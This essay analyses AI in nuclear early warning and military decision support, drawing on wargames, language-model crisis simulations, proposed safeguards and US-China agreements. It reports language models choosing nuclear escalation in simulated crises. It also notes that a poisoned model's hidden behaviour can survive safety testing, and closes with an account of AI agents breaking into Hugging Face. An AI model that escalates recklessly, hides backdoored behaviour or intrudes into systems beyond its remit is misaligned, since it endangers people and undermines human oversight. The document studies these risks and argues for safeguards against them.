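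Petrov later recalled that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he expected a real American first strike to use many more. Besides distrusting the computer, he compared its output with his idea of how a sensible enemy would behave, which the system had no data on. If he had thought the Americans might start with a small strike, he might have passed the same warning to his superiors.

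Horowitz believes nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That may overstate how much depended on him, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. But Petrov would have told them the attack was real, and at Minab a chain of reviewers failed to correct an error passed on to them. How likely the other Soviet officers were to catch the false alarm depends on whether they had evidence of their own.

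Petrov was right in 1983, but one success can't show that human doubt is reliable. If the attack had been real, his report of a false alarm would have made Soviet leaders lose time they could not recover. The crew of the *Vincennes* trusted their own reading of the situation over correct data and killed 290 people.

AI could make doubt like Petrov's rarer. Oko did not use machine learning. Developers of a modern warning model would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, so its errors might be stranger and harder to anticipate than Oko's. If the model rarely gave false alarms, a military might reduce the number of watch officers, and those who remained would have less practice at doubting its alarms.

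Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on a simpler monitoring task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments that were always correct contradicted it. The aid apparently led them to stop using evidence in front of them. Petrov's evidence was in his own head, which arguably made it even easier to neglect.

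Keeping a person in charge of the launch may protect less than it seems to. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) discusses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. But Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told The New York Times that AI will shape all the information about whether to launch, even though nobody is letting it make the decision. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, likewise thinks the fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

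### The case that AI could steady a crisis

Better information can also end a crisis. The neighbour's leader would have had no reason to move her ships if her software had searched the whole base and found the launchers in the repair shed. Some Chinese experts make this argument about nuclear rivals. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that governments with little trust in each other, and little ability to guess each other's intentions, would benefit from more credible reconnaissance. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if people understand its risks better.

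AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 8 minutes to confirm the launch, and an order takes 10 minutes to reach the crews. That leaves the leader 12 minutes. If software cuts confirmation to 2 minutes, she has 18. Horowitz argues that faster detection could allow more deliberate thinking and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. The benefit disappears if the staff launches six minutes earlier instead, or if the software confirms attacks that aren't happening.

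Defenders can use AI as well. Software could plan less predictable routes for mobile launchers or help place decoys. The New York Times review found that Chinese researchers are studying how AI could help missiles get past enemy defences, which would make even a few surviving missiles a more credible threat. Horowitz adds that uncrewed, nuclear-armed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for months could give a small nuclear power a more reliable second strike. But nobody would be on board to notice if something went wrong. Russia has pursued an underwater nuclear drone, Poseidon, though it is unclear how close it is to deployment. The United States, by contrast, planned for its B-21 bomber to carry a crew.

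Horowitz argues more broadly that warnings about AI often assume militaries will behave foolishly. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders want to control whether a conflict escalates, so both have reason to be most careful with nuclear forces. They may respond to the danger by using AI less or keeping more people involved. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

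He admits that there isn't enough evidence to settle the argument, and proposes that both sides may be right at different times. When a technology is new, people often expect too much of it, and overconfident users stop looking for errors. He thinks AI most endangers stability at this stage. After some failures, people may trust the technology too little. The main danger then is that they ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, their confidence eventually comes to match the technology's real performance.

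This fits much of what has happened in conventional war. The CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence were probably overconfident in Horowitz's sense, and Palantir added checks after the Minab strike. It is less convincing for nuclear warning. Officers there get almost no experience of real attacks, and frequent new models could keep them in the overconfident stage.

Recent events also make it harder to rely on military caution. Horowitz points to strict testing in modern militaries, yet the Pentagon has since cut its independent testing office and set up a board to remove barriers to AI. Those changes apply to the military in general, and nuclear forces may well keep tighter rules. But the previous administration made the 2022 promise, and Saalman notes that the Trump administration had not published its own nuclear review as of February 2026.

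### Which conditions favour each view

Horowitz considers the most important condition to be how confident a government is that it could retaliate. The United States has many hard-to-find submarines, so it has little to gain from a risky warning system. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate because they feel more vulnerable. China is somewhere in between, but American success in tracking its missiles could push it towards the vulnerable end and help make it a less stable opponent.

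The type of government matters too, although its effect is less clear. Horowitz expects autocrats who distrust their soldiers to be more willing to accept risky uses of AI, because software lets them rely on fewer people. PLA leaders' distrust of their officers fits this pattern. But an autocrat who wants to make every important decision personally may refuse to delegate anything to a machine.

Horowitz sees the greatest danger when AI improves at a moderate pace, because a system may then impress people so much that they deploy it while it still has serious flaws. AI that improves very slowly may never seem ready for nuclear use, and AI that improves very quickly may become reliable before it does much harm. Even a reliable system could be dangerous, however, because one that could find all of a rival's missiles would undermine the rival's deterrent.

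Hruby and Miller's paper on nuclear-weapon systems, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the balance of benefits and risks depends on the application and on relations between the countries. For example, if surveillance shows each side that the other's bombers are on the ground and its troops are in barracks, neither has much reason to fear a surprise attack. But if one side can follow the other's mobile missiles closely enough to destroy them, the other has more reason to fire them early. The satellites and software may be the same in both cases, so a government that buys them to calm its own fears can't easily prove that it won't use them to find its rival's missiles.

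## What wargames and model experiments show about escalation

Researchers cannot create a real nuclear crisis to test whether AI makes it worse, so they run wargames, in which people make decisions in an invented crisis, and experiments in which language models make the decisions. Wargames can show how officials behave when they or their rivals have AI. Model experiments show what the software would do or recommend, but officials may reject its advice.

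### People facing a rival with AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis game that researchers in Washington ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty to defend the small Orange State. Purple State, also a nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for one piece of intelligence. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple had such systems.

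Purple's moves followed a script that made the crisis steadily worse. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which ranged from diplomacy to military steps. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. In the third, it attacked across the region, hit Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

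Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to most of what the players did. Both groups mixed diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, chose first responses of similar severity, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation similarly. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes and those who didn't preferred a harder conventional attack. The second group argued that hitting harder would stop the war from growing, and they also meant the attack to make up for what they didn't know.

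CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to establish that. If 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other had chosen a hard response, a standard test with about 14 people in each group would miss the difference more than half the time. The single positive result is also weak evidence. CSIS reports six comparisons, and if each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, at least one would occur about a quarter of the time. The players also had no AI of their own to advise or mislead them. The games therefore tested how people react to a rival's unknown software, and they suggest that this uncertainty can itself make people respond more forcefully.

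In a wargame for RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. They used these settings to signal resolve, but the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain might recognize that an enemy ship has turned away to ease tensions, while software that tracks only distance and speed might not.

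The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because only RAND's game included machines that could act before the players had thought. In the other study, people made every decision for Green State, and Purple followed a script. But RAND calls its report exploratory, and a wargame can show that a path to war exists without showing how likely it is. The European Leadership Network recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, although nobody could have calculated the odds of a real war from it.

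### The first experiments with language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run simulated countries. Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design, describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). One model played eight countries, each with its own history and objectives. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran the simulation from a neutral start, after an invasion, and after a cyberattack.

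Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) found that all five models escalated in simulations in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated the most. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The result suggests that RLHF restrains escalation, though one model is weak evidence.

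Those results don't show whether people would have done any better. To address this, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also did not reflect meaningful differences between opponents.

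Elbaum and Panter describe another study, in which Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios. A small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. A military's choice of supplier could therefore affect the advice it gets. Companies have since replaced the models in all of these studies, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

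### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, a professor at King's College London, used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals of about 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

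Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides chose at the same time, and territory generally shifted towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive action. A large enough lead won the game at once. Payne also included accidents. When a model chose any nuclear option, including a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

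At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played both sides, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The table gives each model's record. The percentages include games a model played against itself, but the wins and losses do not.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
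| Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |

Payne describes the 95 percent figure as measuring actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, but his threshold appears to include every action at or above that level, and two of the higher actions are only threats. Some games may therefore count as nuclear use because a model threatened cities without firing anything. The headline of King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for signalling.

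Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. One of the lesser actions was a set of tactical strikes that GPT-5.2 had described as "strictly limited". Any plan for a limited nuclear strike, whoever writes it, carries the risk that events will exceed its limits.

No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which models did about 7 percent of the time. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. For actions at the tactical level or above, Payne's paper gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

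The games' rules explain some of these results. A model that held back while its opponent escalated lost territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, the models were told that if they backed down, their allies would defect one after another. A real leader who fired a nuclear weapon might gain ground and lose several cities, but these games had no equivalent loss for the winner. The win rates therefore don't show that escalation would leave a country better off in a real crisis.

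### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive on average in both kinds of game, but GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

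In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and the side that held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude had predicted another conventional operation because GPT-5.2 had consistently chosen those until then.

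Luck probably doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six had deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in games with deadlines only about 3 percent of the time. But Payne gave deadlines only to certain scenarios, and these often raised the stakes as well. In one, the models were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that they faced the end of their regime and must consider "all options". The deadline or the threat of annihilation may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

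Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 remained restrained. Those rounds offer a better comparison, but the scenario isn't among those he lists for the nine games without deadlines. A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times and change only the time limit. This matters for military staffs because they are most likely to want a model's help when time is short, and a test without a deadline could make the model look safer than it is.

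In the same scenario, Claude showed the most encouraging behaviour in the study when it opened one game by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its stated reasons were that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a false report could cause the war the action was meant to prevent. Claude later escalated gradually and won. Gemini, facing a different opponent in the same scenario, chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn.

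### How a few words reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter think such results have caused too much alarm. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that an officer could make without technical knowledge. They ran the game ten times for each change.

One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose each option is a single word and, at a temperature of 1, a model gives a 70 percent chance to opening talks, 25 percent to a military exercise and 5 percent to a strike. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100 percent, which cuts the chance of a strike to about 0.5 percent. But if the chances of talks and a strike were swapped, the same change would raise the chance of a strike from 70 to 88 percent. A lower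 temperature makes a model more predictable, but it makes the model more peaceful only if peaceful actions were already the most likely.

The other changes added a few dozen words to the prompt (the instructions the model receives). The table shows the average escalation score for each country.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
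| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Adding a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Asking the model to plan how to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking the model to write about de-escalation strategies before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten games to none. The summary of research had much less effect. The prompt may have worked better because a language model builds on the text it has just written, so writing a paragraph about de-escalation makes it more likely to choose a mild action next. Payne's models also had to reflect before every move and still escalated, so the content of the reflection probably matters more than the reflection itself.

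Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. But if fewer than 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, a staff officer who asks for bold options could well increase it with as few words, perhaps unintentionally. They also tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A country that conceded to every enemy demand would therefore score very well in their experiment, although it would lose immediately in Payne's. Neither game rewards protecting a country's interests without a war, which is what a government would want an adviser to help it do.

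### Where the escalation comes from

Models may escalate because they learn from aggressive texts. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats and miss most of the doubts. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a co-author of Rivera's study, also suspects that the training data is responsible, according to The Decoder. She compared the models to Curtis LeMay, an American Cold War general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons.

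A later test suggests that escalation comes from the rules of the game instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own agendas and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game ended in nuclear use only when the researchers gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

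League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the objective or the model causes the escalation. Their games also differed from Payne's in more than one way, including that his models had to choose from a menu. Their idea that the objective may cause escalation fits Rivera's results, because the countries in that study had objectives too. But objectives can't be the whole explanation, since Elbaum and Panter more than halved escalation without changing them. A model's training, its instructions and the rules of the game probably all contribute.

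If objectives do trigger escalation, that is a concern for militaries, because staff officers usually give the model an objective. They ask how to keep a strait open or force an enemy to withdraw, rather than what a country might like to do.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single model in a single scenario, varying only the objectives and whether the players choose from a menu. More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct a bias present in every run. In their Napoleonic wargames, for example, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It was apparently repeating history rather than responding to the state of the game.

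### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Payne's models played leaders, but he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that his concern is with models that advise human strategists. A model could be more or less dangerous as an adviser than as a leader. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and a staff has no reason to ask its software to play such a role. An adviser can also offer several options, and people can reject them all. But a list of aggressive options can still influence a cautious leader. Suppose software responds to the missing launchers by proposing a strike on the base, a strike on the roads around it and a naval blockade. A leader who chose the blockade might think she was being moderate, although nobody had suggested asking the neighbour where its launchers were.

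It is hard to compare the models with people. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in history faced real deaths, and his game had no human players for comparison. League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action, and the human players in Proud Prophet also ended their game in nuclear war. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models reveal little about how people would fight. That is fair, but an official who plans to take a model's advice still needs to know how the model tends to behave.

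The most useful experiment would give human teams the same crisis and randomly assign them to work with or without a model's advice. A third group could use a model with the de-escalation prompt. The experiments on automation bias come close, but they tested whether people accept advice about identifying an aircraft, which is a much simpler question than whether to attack. The trial would also have to be much larger than CSIS's games, which had 29 people. Researchers would need about 160 teams with the advice and 160 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent in the share of teams that choose to strike.

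## Measures within each military and between the two governments

Militaries can make AI advice safer without waiting for such an experiment. An error can lead to a wider conflict only after several stages: software produces the error, people believe a report that contains it, someone orders an action, and the other government responds. Safeguards exist for every stage, but most take time and all can fail.

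### Choosing the questions and testing the answers

Giving AI narrow factual questions and leaving people to judge an adversary's intent, as CSET's 2023 brief advises, prevents some errors. In the case of the missing launchers, staff could ask the software how many vehicles each photograph shows and when the last one left, but not whether the adversary plans to attack. Counting stays as fast as before, but judging intent becomes slower because analysts have to read the evidence themselves.

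Staff can easily get round such a rule. An officer who is not allowed to ask a chatbot "Will they attack?" can ask whether the activity is consistent with preparing an attack, and will get much the same answer. The chatbot can also include an interpretation in a factual answer, for example by saying that the launchers have "dispersed" when the photographs show only that they have left. CSET also suggests considering a complete ban on AI in some areas. A ban is cruder but easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether the software is there.

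CSET's 2025 report recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. A model authorised for one coast in summer would need new permission for another coast in winter, which gives some protection against distribution shift. Forces should also prepare to change a system's settings as conditions and their tolerance of risk change. With a warning system, the people facing a crisis could then decide how much evidence should trigger the alarm, instead of relying on a threshold an engineer may have set years earlier.

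Realistic testing can catch errors before the software reaches a headquarters. Testers play the enemy by building decoys, jamming sensors and feeding in false data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and crises prone to escalation. Such tests might reveal behaviour like that of GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, where it was far more aggressive under a deadline. Testing means a system is fielded weeks or months later, but it takes no time during a crisis.

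Testing can't find everything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research suggesting that a poisoned model's hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, even when testers try to provoke it. Test results also go out of date. CSET's 2025 report recommends certifying units regularly, but if a vendor releases a new model every two months and certification takes one month, staff must spend half their time either waiting or working with an uncertified model. Commanders will probably also ask for exemptions when granting them is most dangerous. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) observes that the pressure to rush new technology into use has historically been highest just before and during wars, and may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

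### Labels and confidence figures

Marking AI-made content keeps a report's professional look from making an error more believable, though it doesn't prevent the error. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for computer code. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, get a person to approve AI changes to functions critical to security or safety, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An intelligence report could likewise list which statements came from a model and what source supports each one.

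Software could add most of this record automatically, so it would take very little time. But the software could miss text that an analyst pastes from a chatbot into a new document, and once nearly every report carries a label, readers will stop noticing it. A useful label therefore has to name the task, because a report marked "AI translated this intercept" needs a very different amount of checking from one marked "AI inferred what the cargo is for."

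Confidence figures help staff decide what to check first, and the 2023 brief lists them among the requirements a military should set for its systems. Showing a figure takes no time, but one based on the peacetime likelihood of an attack will be wrong in a crisis. A better screen would show the detection and false-alarm rates found in testing, let staff enter their own estimate of how likely an attack is, and calculate the confidence figure from all three.

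A percentage based on few cases looks more precise than it is. If three of four past alarms of one type were real, the screen could show "75 percent", but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Staff may also drop the figure when they shorten the report for the leader, so a military would need a rule requiring them to keep it with the claim.

### Independent confirmation and what it costs

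Independent confirmation stops an error before anyone acts on it. Before using force, staff need support for the claim from a source that doesn't depend on the same software, sensor or database entry. At Minab, an analyst who had not seen the military label could have checked a recent satellite image. This safeguard slows decisions more than any of the others because staff have to do it during the crisis.

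Under the checking model described earlier, a check is worth the delay if it reduces the probability of acting on a false picture of the situation by more than the harm from the delay divided by the harm from such an error. The table applies this rule to a ten-minute check.

| Situation | Harm from each minute of delay, as a share of the harm from an error | How much the check must cut the chance of error |
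|---|---|---|
| No fast rival, or a rival that makes the same check | 0.1% | More than 1 percentage point |
| A fast rival that does not wait | 0.2% | More than 2 percentage points |
| A missile approaching a ship | 4% or more | More than 40 percentage points |

If the staff starts with a 40 percent chance of error, as in the model, a good second source should easily cut that chance by two percentage points. No check could cut it by more than 40 points, so the rule needs an exemption for immediate self-defence. The exemption is also the rule's weak point, because a commander in a hurry may call almost any strike self-defence.

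Confirmation also fails when one agency's report copies a chatbot's mistake from another agency's report. Staff can catch this only if each report lists its sources, so independent confirmation works much better in a military that also labels AI-made content.

### Leaders, operators and a fallback

CSET's 2023 brief recommends that senior decision-makers take part as much as possible in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A leader who has watched the software mistake a decoy for a launcher is more likely to ask what else could explain an alarm. Taking part requires a few hours of her time each year and might save time in a crisis, since she will need less explanation. But a vendor can stage a demonstration in which nothing goes wrong, and elections and promotions regularly replace leaders who have learned this. In a better test, the leader would respond to both real and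 false alarms in an exercise and see afterwards which ones she had believed.

The 2025 report, which focuses more on the software's users, recommends exams for operators involved in lethal operations and a responsible AI officer in military units. This officer would record the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. Such records could show whether near misses like the one with the Chinese ship are rare. But officers may hide mistakes that could hurt their careers, and the Pentagon has struggled to staff even its central Responsible AI Division.

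A fallback that works without AI matters most when technicians discover an intrusion, because it reduces the pressure to strike first. Switching to it would slow the military's work greatly. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, those 20 could do only a small part of it without the software. A military therefore has to decide in advance which few functions it must be able to perform by hand, such as confirming a missile launch and contacting its commanders.

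Staff also need to practice the fallback of working without AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. A headquarters could switch the software off for one day a month, but managers who must show high AI use will not want to schedule it.

In the case of the Chinese ship whose cargo a chatbot misidentified, a rule against asking AI what ambiguous cargo is for might have prevented the error. If the analyst had broken that rule, a label would probably have caught the error next. The operation collapsed once officials learned that the analyst had used AI, and a label would have shown them this as soon as they opened the report. Requiring independent confirmation would also have worked, but perhaps only when officers began planning to board. Calibrated confidence might have helped if the chatbot had rated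 its guess as weak and the analyst had kept the rating in the report, but a fallback would have made no difference.

### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support

American policy requires few of these safeguards for decision-support software. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, unlike an autonomous weapon, engages only targets that an operator has selected. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for both types.

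Suppose software proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates. Under the directive, the officer selected the target. The directive's testing requirements can apply to the missile, but not to the software that proposed the building.

NSPM-11's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since then, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum also requires annual reviews after the update, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

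Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the update to cover decision support. Under their proposal, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. The system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning, and military lawyers would review the software as they review a new weapon.

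Reviewing every target would take less staff time than it may seem. If 1,000 targets each went through five reviews of five minutes, the work would take about 420 hours, or one eight-hour shift for some 52 officers. A large headquarters could provide that many. But five minutes only gives an officer time to read a database entry, not to question it, and five officers who read the same wrong entry will probably all approve the target. The record of reasoning has a similar weakness, because a language model can write a sensible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require faithful records when it buys such systems, but nobody can yet guarantee that a record is faithful.

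CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system, so that existing rules for weapons would apply to it. But planners would have to decide which programs count as part of the weapon, since one that translates intercepts can also contribute to a strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the directive's existing definitions, because people already use "autonomous weapons" to mean very different things. Neither approach would clearly have covered the chatbot in the ship case, which produced an intelligence report rather than a target. A separate rule for intelligence reports would fill that gap better than a broader definition of a weapon.

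### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Safeguards inside one military don't control how the other side responds. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention on military AI is improbable in the short term. The United States and China have made three announcements of their own.

| Date | American account | Chinese account | What remains open |
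|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | People must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | How either side would verify it, and what counts as control |
| 25–26 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", and a channel for "AI incidents" | When the channel starts and which incidents it covers |
| 19–20 November 2026 | People involved in military decisions, no autonomous AI in major military actions, and "joint guardrails" | AI always under human control, and more cooperation on AI | The text, the definitions and the timetable |

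Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the 2024 statement at a meeting in Lima. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and does not mention the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that interprets them, or conventional strikes. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but set no specific limits. The statement is a political promise, not a treaty. It rules out a launch ordered by software, which barely slows either military, since neither government had said it wanted to delegate that decision. It does not prevent a president from ordering a launch because software has given a false warning. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign-policy group, proposes putting human oversight of nuclear decisions into federal law. This would bind later American presidents more firmly, but would not bind China.

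Unofficial talks have tried to cover more issues. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from both countries to discuss AI and national security. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI. Negotiating about uses makes sense because the same model could count ships, which few people would object to, or recommend a nuclear strike.

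In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier joint piece from the same dialogue, Sisson proposed building a hierarchy of risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called this a constructive starting point. Such a hierarchy might put nuclear warning at the top, the choice of conventional targets below it and the ordering of spare parts at the bottom. The governments could then begin with the uses where a mistake would hurt both most. The middle of the list, where software like Maven belongs, is difficult because both militaries expect the greatest advantage from speed there.

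The official dialogue came that month, after Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, while the Chinese government said it would happen in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

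Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement because it would also cover conventional war. But the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

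Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. No agreed text has appeared, so it is also unclear whether Beijing accepts Bessent's version.

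### What the incident channel could do

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to deal with AI systems that get out of control. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message saying that the intrusion was an accident and that its source has been shut down could keep the other government from retaliating, and sending it would not slow down either side's forces.

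A government has to know about an accident before it can explain it. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, Washington could not have explained the attack for a week, even with a perfect channel to Beijing.

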